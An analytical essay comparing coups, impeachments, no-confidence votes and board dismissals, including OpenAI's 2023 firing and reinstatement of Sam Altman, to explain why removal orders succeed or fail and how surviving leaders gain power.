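# What Failed Attempts to Remove Leaders Teach About Designing AI Oversight That Binds

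## What a removal attempt is and when oversight binds

Most states and organisations give somebody the right to remove the person in charge. Parliaments can vote out governments, legislatures can impeach presidents, and company boards can dismiss chief executives. AI companies have such boards too. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was asked whether the world should trust him. He answered that it should not trust any one person and added, according to Fast Company Middle East, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

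The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". But more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*), and Altman had his job back within five days of being fired. In January 2024 he said of those days that the board "did have all of the power there". But in March, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice, it didn't quite work".

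So a body can have the legal power to remove a leader, use it, and still fail. This raises the questions of why that happens and whether a leader who survives ends up stronger than before, which would make a failed attempt worse than none.

### The terms

The residents of a block of flats might elect a committee with the power to dismiss the managing agent who runs the building. If the committee votes to dismiss the agent, but the agent disagrees, keeps the keys and goes on sending out bills, the outcome depends largely on people who had no vote on the dismissal. The dismissal works if the bank stops honouring the agent's signature, the caretaker gives the replacement a set of keys and the residents pay their charges into the new account. If the bank decides to wait until things are clearer and the caretaker keeps taking instructions from the old agent, the committee's vote has changed little.

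The agent in this story is the *incumbent*, the leader or leadership group that somebody tries to remove or restrain. The committee is the *overseer*, a person or body with a recognised power to remove, restrain or overrule an incumbent. The bank, the caretaker and the paying residents are *implementers*, the people and organisations whose cooperation an order needs to take effect. An *intervention* is an actual use of the overseer's power, such as a dismissal, a suspension or an order to halt a product release. A *failed intervention* is one that the incumbent or anyone else blocks, ignores or reverses, so that the incumbent keeps or regains the position.

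*Formal power* is what the law, a charter or a contract allows an overseer to order. *Effective power* is what the overseer can order and get others to carry out while the incumbent resists. A committee whose agents have always left quietly has never found out how much effective power it has. Oversight is *binding* when the two kinds of power match when the overseer acts against resistance. Oversight can be binding even when the overseer is wrong, as when a committee dismisses an excellent agent.

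Economists have a neighbouring distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a principal (a board, say) and an agent (its management) have to choose among projects that neither understands at the outset. The principal studies the projects and learns their payoffs with probability E, and the agent learns them with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. An uninformed one does best to approve whatever an informed agent proposes, and that is worth only αB on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the two parties' interests agree. If studying costs her g(E), a principal who holds formal authority can expect

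E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

In the first term, the principal knows what she wants and gets all of it. In the second, the agent has real authority because the principal could overrule him but does not know enough to want to. Aghion and Tirole assume that she "can always reverse her subordinate's decision". Effective power concerns the case that assumption rules out, where an overseer has decided and gives the order, but it does not take effect.

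Both gaps seem to have been present at OpenAI. OpenAI (2023) explained its dismissal of Altman by saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which is a complaint about information. But the directors lost because they could not enforce their decision to overrule him, not because they had approved a proposal they misunderstood.

### Five kinds of removal attempt

Removal attempts differ in who makes them, by what right, and in what the incumbent can throw against them.

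| Attempt | Who acts | By what right | What the incumbent can resist with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Soldiers or other members of the state elite | None; the act is illegal | Loyal troops and police, foreign allies |
| Impeachment | A legislature, in some countries together with a court | The constitution, usually on a stated ground such as serious misconduct | Allied legislators, legal argument, popular support |
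| No-confidence vote | A majority of parliament | The constitution or settled custom; no wrongdoing necessary | Party discipline, the prospect of an early election |
| Recall | Voters, usually after a petition | A constitution or statute | A campaign, challenges to the petition |
| Board dismissal | A company's directors | The company's charter and company law | Staff, investors and partners who may side with the executive |

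*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard definition of a coup attempt, which is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting chief executive. The definition excludes mutinies such as the Nepalese police revolt over bad food rations, because the police never challenged the prime minister. It also excludes the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, because that pressure was legal, and the Tanzanian army that drove out Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979, because it came from abroad. A coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but Powell still applies it in the current version of the dataset. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore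 count as having failed, and OpenAI's board would too under the same threshold.

A "removal attempt" can be lawful or unlawful. A coup is a removal attempt, but it is not an intervention and its plotters are not overseers, because their power has no legal basis.

Votes of no confidence are the ordinary way to end a government in a parliamentary democracy, where a government may stay only while a majority supports it. ConstitutionNet's *Government formation and removal mechanisms* (2017), a primer for people who write constitutions, distinguishes them from votes of censure, which in some countries imply condemnation for wrongdoing and come close to impeachment, though it adds that the difference in practice can be very slight. If a no-confidence vote succeeds, either the government resigns or parliament dissolves for an election, so members who bring down a government may be risking their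 own seats. Prime ministers can also tie a particular policy to a vote on the government's survival. Huber (1996), in *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, modelled this procedure and found that it gives the prime minister a good deal of control over policy. A prime minister can therefore use a confidence vote to discipline the parliament that oversees the government. *The vote of no confidence*, a framework for comparing such rules across countries, notes that parliamentary democracies are making it procedurally harder to terminate a government.

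OpenAI's directors had a stronger formal position than most of these overseers. Their nonprofit board governed the whole company. They did not answer to shareholders, and Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars, could not tell the company what to do (Fortune, 2023).

In all five kinds, implementers must choose whom to obey. Herbert Simon, whose definition of authority Aghion and Tirole quote, held that a boss has authority over a worker if the worker *permits* the boss to select what the worker does. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia led a coup attempt from inside the civilian government. Powell and Thyne write that it failed because Dia could not gain support throughout the military. Officials in an old parliamentary democracy make the same choice so routinely that they hardly notice it, and they do not wait to see whether a prime minister who has lost a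 vote might return. ConstitutionNet insists that the rules should never leave any doubt about who is legitimately in government, which makes sense because clear rules let implementers know in advance what all the other implementers will do.

### Where the comparison is weak

Much of the systematic evidence on failed removals concerns coups, which differ from a board's attempt to remove a leader in ways that do not all skew the comparison in the same direction.

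One difference between a coup and a board's removal of an executive is legality. A soldier who follows the plotters has committed a crime if they lose, whereas an employee who follows a board's lawful order takes a much smaller risk. This should make an overseer's task easier than a plotter's, which makes the outcome at OpenAI more surprising. The use of force is a less clear difference. Soldiers usually take part in coups, but much of the effect of their weapons comes from the threat of using them. Powell and Thyne don't require deaths for an event to count as a coup attempt, and they report that most attempts are bloodless.

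The penalties for losing differ a lot more. Failed plotters can expect prison, exile or execution, so a ruler who survives may be rid of his rivals for good. A director who loses gives up a board seat but can still give interviews, testify or advise a regulator. Any advantage a ruler gains by imprisoning, exiling or killing opponents should therefore not carry over to companies.

The option to leave favours the incumbent when a company tries to remove its leader. Unlike a deposed president, who cannot take the state along, a dismissed executive can join a rival, and in a business that depends on a few hundred specialists, much of the organisation may follow. Microsoft hired Altman after his dismissal and offered to match the pay of any employees who came with him, according to Pringle. Soldiers in a coup mostly choose between two claimants to the same army, but OpenAI's staff could leave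 the company and so deprive both sides of most of what they were fighting over. Threatening to do so was enough. Aghion and Tirole's basic model has no exit option, but they remark that quitting enters naturally once the principal's choice can impose a substantial loss on the agent, as dismissal does.

Evidence from coups is probably most useful for understanding how implementers coordinate and what leaders who survive do to the people who might try again. It is a poor guide to how large any effect would be in a company. Parliaments and legislatures are closer to companies in the legality of removal, but as with coups, there is no rival state that could hire the loser.

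### Four meanings of "stronger"

The claim that a failed attempt strengthens the incumbent can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different meanings in mind.

A failed removal attempt can strengthen an incumbent in four ways. First, the incumbent may stay in office longer than he or she otherwise would have. Second, the incumbent may gain wider discretion, meaning more freedom to decide without anyone's consent. For dictators, political scientists measure something close to this as *personalism*, the degree to which one ruler, rather than a ruling group, controls appointments, the security forces and the party. The main dataset scores it from 0 to 1. Third, the overseers may become weaker. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga argues that a failed coup temporarily reduces the ability of a dictator's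 elite to coordinate to oust him, and tests the idea on purges of the military under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003. Koga expects the same after a *successful* coup that installs a new dictator, so the weakness may come from the upheaval rather than the failure. Fourth, the incumbent may face fewer later challenges. This is the easiest effect to count and the hardest to interpret, since challenges may stop because would-be challengers are afraid, because they have no means left, or because the incumbent has met their demands.

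An incumbent can gain on one measure, such as tenure, and lose on another, such as discretion. Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 but did not rejoin the board until the following March, when the company also announced new directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. He lost nothing on tenure, but the record on his discretion is mixed, at least on paper.

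How a removal attempt affects the incumbent also depends on who counts as the incumbent. Habtom (2023), in *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders*, describes the Austrian Nazis' putsch of 1934, which killed the dictator Engelbert Dollfuss but failed to bring down his regime. His successor arrested 260 Nazis in the Viennese police and drew closer to Italy, which backed Austrian independence. The putsch strengthened the incumbent only if the incumbent is the leadership group rather than Dollfuss himself.

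### Why cause is hard to establish

Overseers and plotters choose which leaders to move against and when. They often act because the leader looks weak, or because he is gathering power and they fear it will soon be too late to remove him. Whatever prompted the attempt may also explain what happened afterwards. Researchers try to get around this selection problem with three comparisons, each of which answers a different question.

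Suppose we score leaders' freedom of action from 0 to 100. In this invented example, leaders who survive a removal attempt average 40 just before it and 50 two years later. Over the same two years, similar leaders whom nobody challenged rise from 40 to 48. Where the attempt succeeded, the successors score 45. Surviving an attempt would appear to add ten points if we compare survivors' scores before and after, five if we compare survivors with successors, and two if we compare survivors with leaders who never faced an attempt.

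Comparing a ruler's power before and after a failed attempt is the most natural way to judge its effect, but also the least reliable. Habtom does this for Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan survived a coup attempt in 2016, detained more than 113,000 people within nine months and was still firmly in power seven years later. Given the scale of the response, it is hard to believe that the attempt changed nothing. But a ruler who was already accumulating power would have had more of it by 2023 anyway, and one whom plotters caught at a low point would have recovered somewhat even without the attempt. Habtom also chose the cases to show how a failed attempt can strengthen a ruler, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Some are not failed coups in Powell and Thyne's sense, since Iraq in 1991 was a popular revolt and Julius Caesar's assassins killed him.

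Comparing failed with successful attempts has the advantage that somebody moved against the leader in both groups. The more the outcome depends on luck, as it can in a coup, the more alike the two groups should be beforehand. But to the extent that the survivors were stronger to begin with, the comparison makes their earlier strength look like an effect of surviving. It also compares the old leader with a new one, which makes no sense for tenure and only some for discretion. An overseer can use it to learn how much depends on winning once the attempt is under way.

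An overseer deciding whether to act needs to know how leaders who survived an attempt compare with similar leaders who never faced one, and then weigh the harm from a failed attempt against the chance of success. Similar leaders are hard to find because incumbents go unchallenged for different reasons. Some have everyone's support, some are feared by everyone, and others may have given way before a vote. Huber found that confidence procedures shape policy "even when these procedures are not actually invoked", and the same is presumably true of a board's power to dismiss. A leader with no recorded attempt against him may therefore have been constrained by a very effective overseer.

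Many removal attempts never get into the record. Powell and Thyne started from 2,141 candidate events in fourteen earlier datasets and set aside about 800. They could not verify that 171 of these had happened, and in another 167 nobody had openly challenged the executive. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. There is less evidence on companies, because directors who drop a dismissal after finding too few votes among their colleagues seldom announce it. The failed dismissals that outsiders can study are mostly those that became public fights, which may well be the ones in which the incumbent had the most support.

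## How an order to remove a leader takes hold or collapses

When a board dismisses a chief executive, the bank, the staff and the investors have to decide whom to obey before they know who will win. Soldiers face the same decision during a coup, and there have been enough coups to study how they make it. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why.

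Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took in a coup, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian's review of Singh's book. They wanted to be on the winning side, and they felt responsible for their soldiers. Both sides also wanted to rule the country rather than ruin it in a civil war, so the losers usually surrendered or fled once the other side began to win. Singh rejects the two main earlier views of coups, which treated them either as battles won by the side with better tactics and stronger forces or as violent elections in which officers back the side they think is right.

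Singh concludes that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). The version he uses resembles a couple who prefer different shows but would rather go to either one together than to their favourite alone. Officers may likewise favour the president or the plotters, but most would join the side they like less if they expected their colleagues to be there. It is therefore stable for everyone to back the president or for everyone to back the plotters, and which occurs depends on what the officers expect of each other.

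### Making a fact

Plotters try to persuade other officers that the coup has already succeeded. Singh, who described the method in 2016 in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, calls this "making a fact". The plotters seize the main television or radio station, shut down the others and announce that they are in charge. The announcement is usually premature, but if unit commanders believe it, they support the plotters and suppress opposition, which makes it true. Speeches about the justice of the cause waste airtime because the broadcast is meant for other officers.

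A broadcast reaches all the commanders at once, and each knows that the others heard it too. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A commander who gets a private message knows what the plotters claim, but not whether the other commanders have heard it or what they think he will do. In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise against President Nicolás Maduro in a Twitter post at about five in the morning. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh pointed out that few people read Twitter at that hour, and that no commander would want state intelligence to see him following Guaidó.

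It also matters who makes the announcement. A general who makes it himself stakes his future on the outcome, which suggests to others that he expects to win. Guaidó appeared with low-ranking soldiers behind him. The Turkish plotters of 2016 made a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, so officers could not tell who was leading the coup. Singh told WNYC Studios that holding a parliament has no tactical value but shows who is in control, much as changing the flag does. He sees violence as a sign of weakness, because plotters whom everyone expects to win rarely need to shoot.

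Incumbents can break the expectation by the same means. King Juan Carlos went on television in military uniform to oppose the Spanish coup attempt of 1981, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the plotters. In Turkey, President Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call half an hour after soldiers stormed state television, according to WNYC Studios. The soldiers did not raid CNN Türk until midnight. Maduro took twelve hours to appear on television, which Singh thought made him look weak, but he stayed in power. A slow response may do little harm when the challenger is also unconvincing.

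The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's most striking case, because the plotters had the support of the top military commanders. Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, had far fewer troops. Orbach writes that Yeltsin's camp spread word that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and at the last moment they called off the attack on the parliament building.

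### Rank and success

Singh's statistical evidence is largely about rank. He divides coups into those from the top of the military, usually led by generals, those from the middle, led by the majors and colonels who command the fighting units, and those from the bottom, led by junior officers and enlisted men. Coups from higher ranks are more likely to succeed. Singh attributes this to "soft power", meaning that generals have the standing and connections to make a takeover look as if it has already succeeded.

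Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, also found a large gap in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. They sorted the plotters by political position rather than strictly by rank, so a colonel who sat in a ruling junta counted as an insider. Officers inside the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and officers outside it in 29 per cent.

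This fits the coordination account, but it fits others too. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, notes that a higher rank may bring more hard power. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, counters this explanation by stating that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. But Capozza also gives a reason to distrust any comparison of success rates. Plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate measures how much risk they will accept, not how hard the regime is to overthrow. If that is right, directors might act at worse odds than generals because they have less to lose, and so fail more often even if their legal position helped them.

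Singh's other statistical evidence is that the results of a country's earlier coups predict the results of later ones. He argues that a record of failure makes officers doubt the next set of plotters. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz is unconvinced, because officers can easily blame earlier failures on the incompetence of those plotters. The case studies are better evidence of how officers think, though seven of the eight come from Ghana.

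### When an implementer obeys

A small model shows how expectations and preferences combine. Suppose an implementer must side with either the overseer or the incumbent. Siding with the eventual winner pays *a*, and siding with the loser costs *c*. The implementer believes that the overseer will win with probability *p*. Finally, *d* is the implementer's own preference for acting on the overseer's behalf, which is negative for someone who would rather help the incumbent. The two choices are then worth

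obeying the overseer: p·a − (1 − p)·c + d

staying with the incumbent: (1 − p)·a − p·c

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2p − 1)(a + c) + d. The implementer obeys if this is zero or more, which means if

p ≥ 1/2 − d / (2(a + c)).

Let a + c = 10. A bank that does not care who runs the company has d = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, so it backs whoever looks more likely to win. Employees who would lose money if the incumbent were removed might have d = −4, which raises their threshold to 0.5 + 4/20 = 0.7. If everyone gives the overseer a 60 per cent chance of winning, the bank obeys the overseer but the employees do not.

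Strictly, *d* includes only what depends on the employee's own choice. If the incumbent's departure would make her shares worthless whatever she did, she would bear that loss whether she obeyed or resisted, so it cancels out of the comparison. The loss affects her decision only if she thinks resisting might help to keep the incumbent, or if colleagues who own the same shares would resent her for obeying.

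Preferences also matter less as the stakes of picking the right side rise. With a + c = 40, the same d = −4 raises the threshold only to 0.55. An officer who may face a firing squad has little room to act on political preferences, which may be why Singh's interviewees gave them so little weight. Employees with other job offers risk less, so we should expect loyalty to an executive to influence them more than loyalty to a president influences officers.

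The probability *p* depends on what other implementers do, which is how cascades start. In an invented example, ten department heads have just heard that the board has dismissed the chief executive. Each initially puts the board's chance of prevailing at 0.6, then lowers it by 0.05 whenever a colleague publicly sides with the executive and raises it by the same amount whenever one sides with the board. They speak in turn, starting with the one who has the most to lose.

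| Department head | d | Chance needed to obey | Board's chance at that point | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Refuses |
| Second | −1.6 | 0.58 | 0.55 | Refuses |
| Third | −0.6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Refuses |
| Fourth to tenth | +0.4 | 0.48 | 0.45, then lower | Refuse |

All ten refuse, although seven of them mildly prefer the board and nine would have obeyed at the outset. If one of those seven speaks first and supports the board, the board's chance rises to 0.65. The head with the most to lose still refuses, which lowers the chance to 0.60, but that is high enough for the next head to obey, and then everyone else does too. The board now gets nine of the ten instead of none, although the people and their preferences are the same.

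Two formal models address where such expectations come from. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers want to join a coup only if others join as well. Once a regime has survived an attempt, everybody knows it is relatively strong. Officers may then hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects nobody else to rebel. In terms of the threshold, one failure lowers the *p* from which the next attempt starts. But the model also has equilibria in which further attempts occur, so surviving one attempt can protect a regime but does not guarantee its safety.

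Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, study signals from outside the elite. A protest pools what many citizens know about a leader and makes it visible to every member of the elite. The elite then "overreact", because each member responds both to what the protest reveals about the leader and to how the others are likely to respond. Casper and Tyson expected protests to help plotters more where the media are free, and their data support this.

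Public signals can also help an incumbent. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, presents a model in which informed citizens may protest to restore a ruler whom insiders have deposed. The letter from OpenAI's staff was a signal that helped the incumbent, because anyone deciding whether to work with the board's new leadership could count the signatures.

### Loyalty, ideology and force

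Singh goes further than the model and holds that ideology does not matter in a coup. Orbach tests this on two attempts outside Singh's period. In one, on 20 July 1944, assurances that the whole army had joined the conspiracy influenced many German officers while it was unclear whether Hitler had survived a bomb. But both conspirators and loyalists assumed that the troops would never follow their generals against a living Hitler, and once the radio announced that he was alive, even supporters of the plot began to desert. Expectations still decided the outcome, but they were expectations about other people's ideology. In the model's terms, some soldiers had a *d* so low that no probability would have moved them (with a + c = 10, anything below −10), and everyone else knew it, which kept *p* low too.

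In February 1936, Japanese junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and Orbach writes that from then on nobody who mattered could support it. The rebels regarded the emperor's authority as divine. If both sides recognise the same higher authority, a clear order from it can settle the contest. An overseer will want to know in advance whether such an authority exists and which side it would take.

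Loyalty can also defeat good messaging. Singh presents a 1967 attempt in Ghana as a near success because the plotters controlled the news and so discouraged senior officers from resisting. Rabinowitz replies that it collapsed when the plotters met mid-level officers loyal to the government, who simply arrested them.

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025), an analysis of 387 coup attempts, provides the strongest evidence that force matters. With other factors held at typical values, plotters who captured the leader succeeded about 84 per cent of the time, and those who did not, about 25 per cent. Some of that gap may arise because plotters who are already winning find the leader easier to catch. But in South Vietnam in 1960, rebels took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, and still lost. President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace long enough for loyal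 divisions to arrive. Capture also works partly through expectations, because a captive leader cannot rally anybody. A board cannot detain the executive it dismisses, who can still call supporters.

Critics have a point that technology has made seizing a broadcaster less effective. The Turkish plotters took over a national station and still failed, and Orbach argues that plotters can no longer silence the other side when people have so many channels. He also credits the crowds who surrounded the tanks, whereas Singh holds that street protest is unlikely to stop a coup. But state television is still useful to plotters. African Arguments' *Burkina Faso’s battle for the airwaves* describes how the soldiers who took power there in January 2022 surrounded the state broadcaster with tanks, restored the internet that the government had cut off, and then announced their success through both.

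A lawful overseer has two advantages over plotters. Many people feel they ought to obey a valid order, which raises *d*. If that feeling were worth 2 to the first department head in the example, her *d* would rise from −4 to −2 and her threshold would fall to 0.6. She would obey, and the cascade would never begin. People also expect others to obey valid orders, which raises *p*. But the model leaves out a third choice, waiting. Capozza argues that in coups undecided people pick a side early because the winners purge the losers. A bank or supplier caught in a boardroom dispute faces no such danger and can wait a week. Meanwhile it will probably keep dealing with the people it already knows, which favours the incumbent.

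### The overseer's first hours

An overseer has to get *p* above the thresholds of enough implementers before the most reluctant of them speak. Private notices to the bank, the staff and the investors are a poor way to start, because they leave each recipient guessing about the others. A single announcement to all of them creates common knowledge. It should name those who made the decision and state when it takes effect and whose instructions now count. A public announcement is also riskier, because everybody will see if implementers refuse.

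The announcement also needs to name a successor, who should preferably appear in person. Otherwise, an implementer who wants to obey the overseer has nobody to take instructions from, and the incumbent remains the only person who can approve a payment or answer a customer. A successor who accepts in public takes a personal risk, as a general does by appearing on television to support a leader's removal. A successor who wavers or asks for the incumbent's return does more damage than an ordinary defector, because others will assume that the successor knows whether the removal is likely to succeed.

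Early support matters most when it comes from people whom other implementers watch. In the invented example, a single early endorsement would have led to eight more. After three refusals nobody would have endorsed the board, because its chance of success had fallen below what even its mild supporters needed before they would act. The overseer's equivalent of the radio station is the company's own channels, such as the staff mailing list, the all-hands meeting and the press office. Controlling these will not silence an incumbent who has a phone and a following, so the realistic aim is to speak first and keep answering questions. Plotters can gain from announcing support they do not have, but an overseer is likely to lose by it, because employees can check with one another within minutes and a false claim would damage the trust that makes people obey lawful orders.

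An overseer has to trade speed against preparation. One who first sounds out the bank, a large investor and a possible successor can announce the dismissal with their support already in place. But each conversation also gives the incumbent a chance to find out and collect endorsements before the announcement.

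## What rulers do after surviving a coup

A ruler who survives a coup attempt knows which officers joined it, and everyone who stayed loyal has watched it fail. Siaka Stevens, who governed Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985, used that advantage quickly.

Stevens owed his office to Colonel John Bangura, whose 1968 coup removed the soldiers who had kept Stevens from taking it. He made Bangura head of the army the following year, but they fell out, largely because Stevens was Limba and Bangura was Temne. When several Temne ministers left the government to found their own party in 1970, Stevens banned it, began removing Temne officers and hired bodyguards from neighbouring Guinea. On 23 March 1971 soldiers attacked his residence. Bangura took charge of the attempt and announced it on the radio while Stevens hid. The army was split until its third-in-command, Lieutenant Colonel Sam King, denounced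 the coup in a broadcast. Other senior officers then arrested Bangura.

Stevens signed a defence pact with Guinea three days after the attack, and the first of 200 to 300 Guinean soldiers soon arrived to protect him. He paid the loyal part of his own army about 40,000 leones to accept the Guineans and give up its weapons. In early April he proposed a new paramilitary force, arguing that the country could not afford a large army. In mid-April parliament passed a republican constitution that politicians had been debating since the 1960s, then amended it to make Stevens an executive president with more power over political and military appointments. He put the army under Joseph Momoh, a fellow Limba who had passed him intelligence during the coup, and had Bangura executed in June. The paramilitary force later helped his party win 84 of the 85 contested seats in the 1973 election. Stevens retired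 in 1985 and handed over to Momoh.

Stevens had started much of this before the coup, but the failed coup removed the people who could have stopped him. He had already begun moving against the Temne officers and had Guinean guards, and the constitution was an old draft.

### How much power survivors gain

Habtom took his explanation of why failed coups help rulers from the political scientists Joan Timoneda, Abel Escribà-Folch and John Chin. Their 2023 study covers dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They counted 139 failed coups using Powell and Thyne's definition and 176 using Colpus, a newer dataset, according to the frequency table in the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*.

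The outcome is the personalism score, which is based on eight signs that a ruler personally controls the state. Four concern the security forces, and four concern appointments and the ruling party. A statistical model estimates the score from these signs, much as an examiner might estimate a pupil's ability from the pattern of right answers. Stevens's score rose from 0.251 before the coup to 0.585 after it.

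Most survivors gain far less than that. A dictator's score rises by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when he survives one. In a model of the months around a failed coup, the predicted score rose from 0.366 to 0.497 within 24 months and then levelled off.

A yearly gain of 0.06 is more than six times the usual drift, but it is small next to the differences between dictators, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.27. If the score were a plain average of the eight signs, each new sign would add 0.125, so a gain of 0.06 would mean about half of the survivors acquired one more power. The well-known cases show much larger gains. In Benin, Mathieu Kérékou's score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 within a year of a failed coup in 1975. Since the average gain is so much lower, many survivors must have gained little or nothing.

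The online appendix has separate estimates for each sign, using the three years before and after a failed coup.

| Sign of personal control | Change, Powell and Thyne's coups | Change, Colpus coups | Evidence of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty | +0.160 | +0.235 | Strong |
| Purges officers | +0.076 | +0.160 | Strong |
| Controls the security apparatus | +0.098 | +0.087 | Weak |
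| Creates a paramilitary force or guard | +0.037 | +0.067 | Weak |
| Controls appointments to high office | +0.124 | +0.099 | Strong |
| Creates a new party | +0.066 | +0.072 | Weak |
| Chooses the party's executive committee | −0.002 | −0.031 | None |
| Party committee absent or a rubber stamp | +0.057 | +0.016 | None |

For seven of the signs, an increase of 0.1 means that ten more rulers in a hundred show it. Promotion for loyalty has three levels instead of two, so its figures look larger than the others.

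Rulers who survive a coup gain power mainly over the security forces. The security half of the score rises by 0.090 or 0.128, depending on which list of coups the researchers use, and by 0.073 or 0.083 if they leave out purges. The other half rises by 0.051 or 0.042, which could be chance, but one part of it, control over appointments to high office, clearly rises. The appointments result is probably the most relevant one in the table for an overseer, because a company's chief executive has no army.

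### Separating the coup from the ruler

In the model, the predicted score falls from 0.385 three years before the coup to 0.36 one year before it. The scores therefore do not show that the average survivor was already gathering power before the coup. He may have been at a low point, though, and might have regained some power even without the coup.

To deal with this, the researchers used a *synthetic control*, which is a weighted mixture of other rulers that imitates the survivor's score up to the coup. Afterwards the mixture stands in for what would have happened without one:

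effect at month t = Y(t) − [w₁·Y₁(t) + w₂·Y₂(t) + …]

Here Y is the survivor's score, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the other rulers' scores, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a survivor scores 0.40 just before the coup and two other rulers score 0.30 and 0.50. Weighting those two equally gives 0.40, which matches the survivor's score. A year later the two score 0.31 and 0.51, so their weighted average is 0.41. If the survivor then scores 0.47, the estimated effect is 0.47 − 0.41 = 0.06.

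The researchers' actual estimate was also 0.06. Across 23 periods of rule with a failed coup, the survivors were that far ahead of their mixture of comparison rulers after twelve months. The comparison rulers came from 39 periods of rule with a successful coup but no failed one. The researchers reasoned that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds, so these rulers had probably faced a similar risk of a coup.

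Two of these choices could make the effect look larger than it is. Rulers heading for overthrow may be the ones who were failing to gather power, which would exaggerate the survivors' gains by comparison. The researchers also left out rulers who were overthrown in a coup within three years of the failed one, because they needed the same leader in place throughout. But the first coup may well have weakened a ruler who falls to another a year later. The 0.06 applies to survivors who then stayed in power for some time, and an overseer cannot know in advance whether the incumbent will be one of them.

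The result holds up against some other explanations. Failed coups predict higher personalism scores one, two and three years later, but high scores do not predict failed coups, so reverse causation seems unlikely. The study also includes placebo tests, which apply the same analysis to events that should not have the effect. If rulers only needed an excuse to grab power, personalism should also rise after failed assassinations. Instead, it falls sharply and then recovers slowly. After the start of a civil war, it dips slightly and returns to its earlier level. The study's argument explains why personalism does not rise after an assassination attempt, since a lone gunman reveals little about the ruler's colleagues, but it does not explain why personalism falls.

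The long-run evidence is weaker. In the three years on either side of a failed coup, the estimated increase is between 0.065 and 0.136, and statistically significant in all ten versions of the analysis. Over rulers' whole careers, and with controls for wealth, growth, oil and military spending, it shrinks to between 0.042 and 0.058, either because the advantage fades or because other dictators catch up. Only three of the eight versions of this longer analysis are significant even at the lenient 10 per cent level.

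### Four things a failed coup reveals

Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin start from the idea that a dictator's colleagues keep him in check because they can overthrow him. A failed attempt makes that threat much weaker for a while and gives the ruler a chance to make his advantage permanent. The researchers argue that he can do so because the attempt gives him and the people around him four kinds of new information.

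A ruler who survives a coup learns that the threat is real and that his existing arrangements do not deter it. He also has a strong motive to prevent another attempt. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch 2023) cites figures showing that about 2 per cent of leaders who leave office in the regular way are in prison or dead within a year, against 36.6 per cent of those forced out irregularly. A dismissed executive does not face these dangers, so the motive should be weaker in a company, though an executive who has nearly lost the job will surely want to prevent a second attempt.

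A ruler who survives a coup also learns who is disloyal. People in a dictatorship hide what they think, but a coup forces senior officers to pick a side in public. Curtice and Arnon, however, argue in *Deterring threats and settling scores* that rulers have trouble identifying their opponents after a failed coup, which is why retaliation lasts longer than it does after a successful one. Both could be true, since a failed coup exposes the people who acted but leaves the ruler guessing about those who sympathised and waited. This problem hardly exists in a boardroom, where the directors who voted for a dismissal are usually known by name, whether or not the dismissal holds.

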